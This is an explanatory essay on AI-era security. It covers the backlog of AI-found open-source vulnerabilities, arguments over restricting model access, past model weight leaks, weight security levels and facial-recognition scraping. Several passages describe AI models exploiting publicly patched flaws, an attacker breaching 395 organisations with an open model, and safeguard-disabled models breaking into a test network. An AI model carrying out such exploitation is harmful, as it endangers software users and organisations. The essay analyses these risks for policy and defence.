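Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated serious. Of these, 90.6% were real flaws, and 62.4% were both real and serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%).

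Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most of the reports were recent, and maintainers customarily have 90 days before the finder publishes the details. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches. Maintainers were also already overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

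The two-week average is probably too optimistic, because an average over finished patches so early in the programme would leave out the hardest repairs, which maintainers were still working on.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He found "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws.

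Anthropic has good reason to withhold the details of an unpatched flaw, since they would help attackers. It instead keeps a public ledger with a coded fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Outsiders can't read the flaw from the fingerprint, but when Anthropic later publishes the details, they can check that the two match. The ledger addresses part of Schneier's complaint, but it doesn't explain why so few flaws had been fixed, and it can't show whether another model would have found the same ones.

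### Would the repairs finish in time?

The later figures cover flaws of every severity, so they can't be compared directly with the 75 out of 530. The right baseline is Anthropic's 22 May total for all severities, quoted in a message on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list. The 2 November totals come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

| Flaws of all severities in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
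|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

The second count came nearly seven months after Glasswing launched, at the upper end of AISI's estimate of the buffer. By then, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them.

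Between the two counts, maintainers patched about 99 flaws a month while Anthropic reported about 650. If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November, maintainers working at that rate would need 45 months to clear the backlog. They would clear 9% to 16% of it in the first four to seven months.

Many of the reports may not need a patch, so the backlog may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Even if only the 1,862 reports that outside firms reviewed are worth fixing, and all 629 patches were for those reports, the remaining 1,233 would still take just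 over a year to patch.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixed flaws, 15 more than in September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains why this count is lower than 629. The ledger marks 217 flaws as "fixed", while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger number is the better measure of protection. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, as KIberblick notes, and has an interest in the comparison.

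VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. Either most of the flaws weren't very useful to attackers, or they were fixed in time. Either way, the number of unpatched flaws poorly predicts the number of break-ins. One serious flaw in software that every hospital uses matters more than many obscure ones, and Anthropic says it prioritizes the most serious flaws.

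Patching 12% of the flaws could reduce harm by less than 12%, since an attacker may use an unpatched flaw instead.

Companies patch flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. They fixed about 700 flaws a week, compared with 23 a week for the open-source reports. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually need a volunteer to read a stranger's report and agree with it.

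The shortage is of people, so more scanning won't relieve it. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws and lacked the staff to check the rest. The new service lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves, which works for well-staffed projects but could give small ones more results than they can handle. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because there were too many to handle privately.

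### From a patch to a protected machine

Owners also have to install the patches. Moody's, the credit-rating firm, found that flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine. If a maintainer spends two weeks on the repair and owners then take three months to install it, the total is about three and a half months. That would just fit within the shortest estimate of the buffer, provided someone found and reported the flaw on the first day.

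Publishing a patch also puts users at risk until they install it, because attackers can study the change to learn what was wrong. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls the delay between a patch's release and its installation the "patch gap". Her team, Google's Project Zero, looks for flaws in other companies' software. It used to give those companies 90 days to make a patch and users another 30 to install it. She now considers that far too slow, and says it is reasonable, if imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch appears.

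Open models are already good enough to exploit newly public flaws. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox flaws whose fixes Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that in late summer one person with a cheap open-weight model compromised 395 organisations, half of them schools, within days of the flaws' disclosure. This account appeared in a venture capital firm's newsletter, so it deserves some caution, but it names the security company that counted the victims.

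The adaptation buffer has therefore mostly disappeared for publicly known flaws. It still matters for undiscovered flaws, since a better model may be the first to find them.

One response is to give maintainers less time. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the 90-day deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, the new deadlines start in 2027 and were shortened because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. The ledger offers some support for this. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November, though Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so many of the November duplicates may be older.

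A shorter disclosure deadline should get a company with a security team to move faster. It may do little to speed up a volunteer who has already asked for fewer reports, and if the deadline passes without a patch, publishing the details leaves users worse off. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer who found that a rumour of a flaw was enough for an AI agent to locate it. Keeping a flaw quiet while maintainers work on it may therefore soon protect users for only a few days.

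Faster delivery avoids some of this conflict. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, and most home users install them with little effort. Hospitals and power companies can't restart their equipment as easily, so Anthropic recommends measures for them that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as multi-factor logins, stricter default settings and thorough logs.

### Restrict, delay or adapt?

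*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known case for restricting access. Toner describes its plan as tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights against theft, and building safeguards that stop models from helping attackers. She accepts most of the reasoning behind it: that AI could soon make terrible attacks much easier, that enough people want to commit them, that society isn't ready, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions. But she rejects the conclusion that access must be restricted indefinitely, because enforcing that would eventually mean watching nearly everyone.

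The Glasswing figures support the case for restriction. If defenders with a seven-month head start, a superb tool and wide publicity can patch only an eighth of the reported flaws, adaptation is unlikely to be complete when an open model catches up. If a single attack is enough to cause a catastrophe, stopping most attacks may not be enough.

But restriction would have to last almost four years for maintainers to clear the November backlog at the present rate. Nobody has kept a level of hacking ability out of open models for nearly that long. Clearing the backlog within seven months would take about 640 patches a month, six and a half times the present rate, or 13 times if new reports kept coming at the same pace. That is a lot to ask of volunteers, but it seems more realistic if a programme paid engineers to help them, given how quickly companies fix their own code.

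Toner therefore wants a limited delay and an urgent effort to use it. She is happy for companies to keep their newest models private while open ones follow months or years later. She suspects that many people who call for "nonproliferation" would settle for this, since when pressed they talk about a delay of a year or two and giving defenders time. If she is right, much of the dispute is over how long a restriction should last and who should pay for the repairs.

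Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour resilience more strongly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that restricting access is hard to enforce and concentrates AI in a few companies, so one failure could affect everybody. They would put most defences close to the targets, for example in filters that catch fraudulent emails, and let many people use AI to build these defences. The 2,100 patches support their argument, because companies made them with a model that anyone could buy.

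Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in defending itself when OpenAI's models tried to break in. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos replies in the same article that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

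Wide access to a new model helps some defenders more directly than others. Hugging Face has staff who can use a new model against an intruder overnight. A small hospital has to buy its defence from someone else, so wide access helps it only when a supplier has built the model into a product. Selective access can reach some of those suppliers without giving attackers access too. In October, Anthropic let more vetted security teams use its strongest models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still expect repairs to remain the bottleneck.

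### If progress is too fast

Toner concedes that adaptation may fail. She thinks society's chances are poor if several new dangers arrive within a few years, together with economic upheaval and international conflict. She applies the idea only to misuse by people, and is much less confident that it would help if humans lost control of an AI system.

AI hacking ability is already advancing quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth per year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. The estimate depends on few long tasks, and AISI doesn't treat it as a forecast.

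AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that two of the newest closed models, both from OpenAI, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run they completed. The network had stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so the public versions wouldn't behave this way. But if open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one of them could do the same in the first half of 2027.

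Toner also worries that someone will find a way to make already public models much better at hacking. Z.ai came close to doing this with GLM-5.3, and a buffer can end early if attackers manage it.

Supporters of restriction can reasonably reply that if AI improves this fast, the strongest models need to be held back only until defenders can use them to repair software far more quickly, which might take a year or two. A short restriction is also much easier to enforce than a permanent one. But this argument assumes that defenders can install the repairs at that speed, which the patching figures give little reason to expect, and that nobody steals the weights in the meantime.

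Narayanan and Kapoor would question whether a model's success in a simulation translates into real damage so soon. Only two of the 442 flaws Anthropic catalogued are known to have led to attacks, which is some evidence for their view, but the 395 organisations in Ezra and Zhang's account are evidence against it.

The faster AI progresses, the more sense it makes to spend money on protections that don't depend on knowing which flaw an attacker will use. Within a four-month buffer, a hospital can set up offline backups and practise working without its computers. Both would still help against a model that appears two years later, as long as someone keeps testing the backups.

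## Does a leaked model leave more options than a published one?

Keeping a model's weights secret gives defenders time to adapt, but a leak ends this adaptation buffer for that model at once. After a leak, the developer still has some rights it would have given up by publishing, and there may be only a few copies for a short while. But nobody has prepared the model for public use or warned the people it could harm.

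News reports use "leak" both when outsiders get a copy of the weights and when they only manage to use the model on the developer's servers. The developer can shut outsiders out of its servers, but it can't recall copied weights, just as Z.ai can't recall GLM-5.2.

### Three models that got out

In October 2022 Anlatan had just added an anime-style image generator to its subscription service, NovelAI. On 6 October an intruder got into its systems and its source code leaked, according to a copy of Wikipedia at iiab.live. The image model's weights leaked too. On 12 November Anlatan complained to Google about the distribution of its leaked "checkpoint" files, which are saved copies of a model's weights. NovelAI also sent GitHub a takedown notice, dated 30 November (GitHub, 2022), and GitHub gave the owners of the affected projects a chance to make changes before it removed anything. The complaints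 relied on copyright, although NovelAI was already in trouble in Japan for training on a site that reposted artists' pictures without permission.

By then hobbyists were merging the leaked model with others. A merged file blends the numbers from the original models, so it doesn't match the leaked file and its ancestry is hard to prove. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* (roughly, "suspected copyright infringement"), one user posted the complaints sent to Google as evidence against Anything v3.0, a popular anime model. Others replied that Anlatan had never complained about that model. Many later anime models descend from the leaked one, often through several rounds of merging.

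Meta's LLaMA was a set of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. From 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. CyberScoop reports that Meta approved applicants case by case. On 3 March, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. One user asked Meta, on its GitHub page, to add the link.

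People soon put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. One request, dated 20 March, concerned a GitHub project that others had already copied. Meta alleged that all or most of the copies infringed its rights in the same way, so GitHub applied the request to the whole network of 403 projects (GitHub, 2023). This removed the projects from GitHub but did not affect the torrent.

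Derivative models appeared almost as quickly. On 13 March researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, made for less than $600 by training the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. Vicuna's developers at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, to avoid distributing LLaMA itself. Users had to supply the original weights, which anyone without Meta's approval could get from the torrent.

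On 6 June the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risks of the release. They thought Meta should have known that the model would spread, given how weakly it had protected it. Six weeks later Meta published a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, with a licence that allowed commercial use by all but the largest technology companies. Some people credit the leak for this change, which is plausible but hard to show, since Meta had shared models with researchers before.

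The Miqu model leaked through a customer. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face without explanation, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, in most early tests, and that in one it beat every model except GPT-4.

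Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model, which the company had built by retraining Llama 2. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Mensch commented that the poster "might consider attribution", but didn't demand the model's removal. The leaked version was quantized and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify whose copy leaked. Somebody had already made an unquantized version.

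### Has it happened since?

No developer appears to have confirmed a leak of a leading model's weights in 2025 or 2026. Bengio and colleagues also knew of no documented theft, which seems to conflict with the NovelAI case unless they meant leading general-purpose models.

The nearest case is Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and trains models for over 10,000 customers. Criminals broke into its systems twice in October 2026. The company said the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, says explicitly that these included unfinished weights. The weights were probably from customers' own versions of open-weight models. If so, the theft matters a lot to those customers but adds little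 to what attackers could already download. The weights don't seem to have appeared in public.

Other recent leaks involved code. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that in May 2026 a criminal group offered about five gigabytes of Mistral's internal code for up to $25,000. At two bytes per weight, five gigabytes would hold 2.5 billion weights, enough only for a small model. Mistral said nobody had compromised its research environments. In September the company denied a second breach, and Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, thought the code then on sale looked a lot like the code offered in May.

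Anthropic accidentally exposed the code of its programming tool, Claude Code, that spring. People cloned it over 8,000 times on GitHub despite mass takedowns, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8000 times*. The tool sends requests to a model on a server, so a copy of the code doesn't include the model.

### Outsiders inside Mythos

A handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, though only members of Project Glasswing were meant to have it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relates Bloomberg's account that one of them did contract work for Anthropic and that the group guessed where to find the model. They reportedly didn't use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through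 one of its suppliers.

This was leaked access, since there is no sign that the group obtained the weights. Anthropic could close the route and check its records to see what the group had asked for.

But Anthropic had to know about the intruders before it could shut them out. The group reportedly still had access more than two weeks after the announcement, and no public account seems to record when that access ended. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in an evening because it meant to shut out everyone, but finding a few unauthorised users among thousands of authorised ones is harder. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen with so many people involved. If 5,000 people could use the model and each had a one in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one lapse would be 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰,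 or about 39%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, but the only evidence he gave was how easily this group had done so.

Gangs already hijack companies' accounts with AI providers and resell the access, according to Google findings described in Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Some victims were charged over $100,000 in a day, and for a few the charges reached $1 million before someone revoked the access and ended the losses.

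But as with Fable 5, people keep the answers they have already received, and intruders who had enough answers could use them to train an imitation of the model. The imitation would probably be weaker, but the developer would have no control over its weights.

### What a leak leaves to work with

| | Published weights | Leaked weights | Leaked access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the model off | Impossible | Impossible | Possible once the developer notices |
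| Legal claims | Against people who break the licence | Against the leaker and commercial users | Against the intruders |
| Removal by hosting sites | If the model breaks a site's rules | Also because the uploader had no right to share it | Nothing to remove |
| Copies at the start | Many within days | Perhaps one | None |
| Testing for open use | Possible before release | Unlikely | Less necessary |
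| Notice to defenders | Possible before release | None, unless the developer discovers the theft early | None at first |

A developer has more legal options when a model leaks than when it is published, but each has gaps. Publishing under a permissive licence gives everyone permission to use the model, which a leak does not. In the United States, the developer of a leaked model could try copyright, trade secret law or contract. Courts haven't settled whether copyright covers weights, which are calculated by a computer rather than written by a person. Trade secret law protects only information that is still secret, which is hard to claim for a file that thousands of people have downloaded. As a contract, Meta's licence for LLaMA binds the researchers who accepted it, but not someone who found the model on 4chan.

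A bank would still avoid building a product on a leaked model because it has a lot to lose in court, but a ransomware gang wouldn't be deterred by that risk. So these claims mainly protect the developer's income. They protect possible victims only where the likely abusers are casual users, as with fake sexual images.

The small number of copies could matter more, because police might find the thief before a stolen model spreads, which can't happen with a published model. A thief who wants to sell the model has a reason not to post it, since buyers are unlikely to pay for a file they can get for free. But this chance depends on the developer noticing the theft and ends if the thief posts the file publicly, and even an arrest doesn't prove that there are no other copies.

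Despite these advantages, a leaked model is one that nobody prepared for open use. OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss before publishing it, and Z.ai gave maintainers two weeks before it released GLM-5.3. The developer of a closed model may have tested it only with the filters on its own servers, and a stolen copy doesn't include those filters.

The developer can make up for part of this. It still has the model, so it can test what someone could turn the stolen copy into, publish the findings that help defenders, and privately warn the makers of vulnerable software. These are probably the most useful steps after a leak, because they work however many copies exist. But defenders would have to fix the flaws before attackers exploited them. If the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April, attackers would have had the model while nearly all the flaws it was finding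 were still unfixed.

### How long the advantages lasted

| | NovelAI | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of leak | 6 October 2022 | 3 March 2023 | About 28 January 2024 |
| Who had the file | An intruder | Someone with access to the researchers' version | A customer's employee |
| Earliest dated complaint | After 37 days | After 17 days | None known |
| What the developer did later | Sent more notices | Published a successor after 137 days | Confirmed the leak after three days and asked for credit |

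The companies may have sent earlier complaints that left no public trace, but even a quick complaint would have come late. If the number of copies starts at one and doubles daily, it exceeds 130,000 after 17 days. The real rate is unknown, and for LLaMA it may have been faster at first, since a public link lets many people download at once. The period when few people held a copy probably lasted hours for LLaMA and Miqu.

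Hosts had grounds for removal for longer. GitHub could still take down 403 projects more than two weeks after the LLaMA leak, but by then removals did little to limit who could get the model. Derivatives weakened the grounds for removal further, because it can be hard to tell whether a model descends from a leaked one. Users disagreed about whether Anything v3.0 did, and a host can't easily tell either.

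Meta's legal claims against commercial users lost most of their value when it published Llama 2, because companies that had been afraid to use LLaMA could now use a better model for free. Within three days, Mistral gave up the chance to have Miqu removed, perhaps because the model was old and the company had made its name by giving models away. Anlatan kept its claims, but they couldn't keep its model out of the free models that competed with its service.

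The missing documentation mattered least for LLaMA, because Meta had already described the model in a research paper. Miqu's users spent three days guessing which model they had, until Mensch told them.

All three leaked models were also similar to a public model, or soon would be. NovelAI's was a version of Stable Diffusion, and Miqu was based on Llama 2. None had anything like the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, so the mild consequences of these leaks are weak evidence of what a leak would do now.

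### Keeping the next model in

RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, concludes that there is no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public. The same is true after a leak has spread, so money for security is better spent on models that are still secret. RAND, an American research organisation, sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should keep out:

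| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

To work out what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 kinds of attack. It scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker. A defence belongs to the lowest level whose attackers have a realistic chance (a score above 1) of carrying out the attack it blocks. The scores are rough averages of opinion. The experts agreed fairly well about weaker attackers and much less about states, so the requirements for levels 4 and 5 are the least certain.

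A security level describes a whole system, and a developer can undermine it by handing out the weights. Meta sent LLaMA to outside researchers and Mistral gave its model to a customer, so stronger security at their own data centres wouldn't have prevented either leak. RAND points out that most people who use weights don't need to read all of them, so a developer can let them work through an interface that resists copying. This would have suited many of the outside researchers who received LLaMA, though not those who wanted to study or retrain the model.

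The size of current models also makes them slower to copy out of a data centre. At two bytes per weight, the largest LLaMA model took up 130 gigabytes, and a closed model as large as Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes. If a data centre limited outgoing data to 100 megabits per second, copying out LLaMA would take just under three hours, while the larger model would take more than five days. That would give a security team more time to notice, provided the limit covered every route out of the data centre.

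A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that the level companies have reached isn't publicly stated anywhere and can only estimate it. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 that were meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most capable states. That would put its goal somewhere near level 3, though a goal is weaker evidence than an outside test. A year later, the Mythos intruders got in through a supplier, but they reached the model's interface and not its weights.

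Level 5 is still some way off. The first version of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in May 2026, and it aims for systems that could "plausibly thwart" the strongest state operations. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's study, proposes a national effort to reach that level and warns that AI models will increasingly help less-resourced attackers. If they do, a company that doesn't improve its security may fall to a lower level, because criminals will be able to do what only states could do when RAND made its estimates.

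Even if the weights were perfectly protected, the knowledge of how to make them could still leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to research methods and design know-how. It finds these harder to contain than weights, since an employee can pass some of them on in a brief conversation. A rival that learns a method this way still has to pay for computing and train its own model, so defenders have more time than they would if the weights were stolen.

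## Whose faces can still be protected after mass scraping?

After mass scraping, protection is mainly possible for people whose photos nobody has collected yet, and to some extent for people who no longer look much like their stored photos. Someone who copies a face database can search it the same day, whereas a company that steals a training method still has to build a model.

### From a photo to a search result

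Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to police, uses programs called "crawlers" to find faces on public web pages. It collects each image the crawlers find, as Williams, Church and Butler (2025) describe in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)*. Software then computes a face template, which Hamilton (2026) calls a "facial vector" in *In re Clearview AI*, a US appeals court opinion. A customer uploads a photo of a stranger and receives the other photos of that person, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the stranger's name, friends, politics and religion.

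Real templates usually contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show how matching works. Suppose Anna's stored template is (1, 4, 2), Ben's is (5, 1, 3), and a security camera's picture of an unknown woman gives (2, 4, 2). The distance between two templates is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. It is √(1² + 0² + 0²) = 1 for Anna and √(3² + 3² + 1²) ≈ 4.4 for Ben, so the system returns Anna. It would also return Anna if the woman were a stranger who looked like her. The system can't return the stranger, for her own picture or anyone else's, unless she is in the database.

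A developer first has to train the software on many photos of the same people, until it gives similar numbers for two pictures of one person. The photos in this training dataset help the software recognise everybody, whereas adding someone's photo to a searchable database lets customers find that person.

People can't change their faces as they would a leaked password. A face produces nearly the same recognition template from one year to the next, and people show it to every camera they pass. According to *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021), software trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30. TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach* reports that in August 2026 a researcher found an unprotected database at ClarityCheck, a reverse image search service. It held 450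 gigabytes of data, including over nine million user images. Securing the database won't help anyone whose photo an intruder has already copied.

### What happened to withdrawn datasets

In April 2019, the makers of two well-known training datasets responded to criticism of how they had collected the pictures by taking the datasets offline. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M was a collection of celebrities' photos from the web, and Duke University's DukeMTMC contained camera footage of people walking around its campus. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) later examined 946 papers that cited these two datasets, a third called Labeled Faces in the Wild, or anything derived from the three.

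| What remained after the withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | On two public archives | None found |
| Derived datasets containing original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories with models trained on the data | 20 | None found |
| Uses in papers from 2020, in a 20% sample | 54 | 73 |

If the sample is typical, researchers in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives about 270 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives about 365 times. Some of these projects must have started before the datasets were withdrawn. But MagFace, a face recognition model trained on MS-Celeb-1M data, came out in March 2021, nearly two years after Microsoft withdrew the dataset.

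After Duke deleted its footage, Peng and colleagues couldn't find the original anywhere. The deletion made little difference, though, because most researchers were using datasets derived from the footage, such as cropped pictures for recognising the same person on different cameras. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, separately counted 135 papers that used the Duke data, at least 116 of them through derived datasets, and called the removal a "cosmetic response".

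The withdrawals also left researchers unsure whether they should stop using the data. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking ethics rules, but not through an official channel. MS-Celeb-1M's licence, which had banned redistribution, disappeared with its website. The licence had also allowed only non-commercial research, yet 18 of the 21 repositories that Peng and colleagues found offered their models under commercial licences.

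Peng and colleagues want dataset creators, users and conference committees to share responsibility for a dataset throughout its life. A conference that rejects papers based on a withdrawn dataset gives academics a good reason to avoid any copy of it. Such a policy wouldn't affect a company that uses the data without publishing.

### Ordering a company to delete its models

A regulator can order a company to delete a model as well as the photos it was trained on, since the model can remain useful without them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did this in 2021 with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. Everalbum had used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses, and had kept photos after people closed their accounts. The FTC ordered it to delete those photos, any face templates it had made without consent, and the models it had developed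 with users' pictures.

Such an order is more likely to work than a dataset withdrawal, because it applies to a company that regulators can identify and punish. It also removes the commercial reward for taking the photos. But Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said its latest model already used no data from Ever customers. If so, the order hardly reduced face recognition worldwide, and its main value was probably as a warning to other companies.

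Anyone could download models trained on MS-Celeb-1M from 20 repositories, and an order to Everalbum couldn't remove them. Even deleting all of those models wouldn't remove anyone from Clearview's database, since Clearview could search its photos with a different model.

### Clearview kept growing

Clearview had over 3 billion images when The New York Times exposed it in January 2020, according to *Steal Your Face*. The total was 20 billion in March 2022 (IAPP, *Clearview AI now features 20 billion facial images*, 2022) and had passed 40 billion by November 2023 (Biometric Update, *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database*). Fortune (2024) put it at more than 50 billion that September, and Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*, now gives over 70 billion.

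These figures are Clearview's own claims, and they are numbers of photos, not people. 70 billion photos would average eight or nine for each person alive, but some people must have hundreds and others none.

Over the same period, five European regulators fined the company:

| Country | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Early 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
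| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in April 2023 |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The fines in euros add up to €95.7 million, which is consistent with the "nearly 100 million" in The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). France also ordered Clearview to stop collecting and processing the data of people in France without a legal basis, to delete what it had, and to show within two months that it had done so. According to EDPB's *Facial recognition*, Clearview sent no proof, so France added the €5.2 million.

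noyb, an Austrian privacy group, says that Clearview simply ignores the EU's regulators and that they have found no way to enforce their decisions against an American company. In October 2025 it filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. A prosecution could make the managers personally liable and even put them in prison, which would be most worrying for any who travel to Europe.

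Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, objected to the French order, saying that a public photo doesn't show whether someone is French, so the company couldn't pick out French residents' photos to delete. That makes deletion by country difficult, but it is a weaker excuse for continuing to collect photos, because the company could at least stop visiting French websites and skip pages that mention a French address.

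Clearview added about 50 billion of its 70 billion photos after March 2022, by which time Italy had already fined the company. If collection had actually stopped then, none of those photos would have entered the database. The number of people protected would have been far smaller than the number of photos, since many of the photos show people who were already in the database.

### The British appeal

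Britain is the only European country where Clearview has contested its fine. In 2023, a tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator, had no power to fine the company or order it to delete British residents' data. A higher tribunal largely reversed this in October 2025. It held that Clearview's work related to monitoring people's behaviour in Britain, and that having foreign police as customers didn't exempt the company from British data protection law (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025).

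Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The arguments concern whether the company itself monitors behaviour, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether it escapes the law because those customers are foreign states. In *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, Rijo (2026) reports that Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator, argues that governments may have immunity but a private company doesn't acquire it by working for them. If Clearview won on all three points, a scraper that sold only to foreign governments could collect British faces without breaking British data protection law.

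Even if the regulator wins, the case goes back to the first tribunal, which still has to decide whether the fine and the deletion order were justified. The order dates from May 2022, so the delay already exceeds four years. Clearview argues that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). That suggests deletion would hurt the company much more than the £7.5 million fine would, and that it will keep resisting for as long as it can.

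### Who isn't in the database yet?

Children are the largest group that keeps renewing itself. A newborn isn't in anyone's database, but parents, schools and sports clubs soon begin posting pictures. Suppose that each year a scraper finds a first photo of one in ten of the children not yet in its database. By their tenth birthday, the database would include 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of the children born this year. A measure that halved the yearly rate from birth would lower this to 40%, while starting the same measure at age five would lower it only to 54%.

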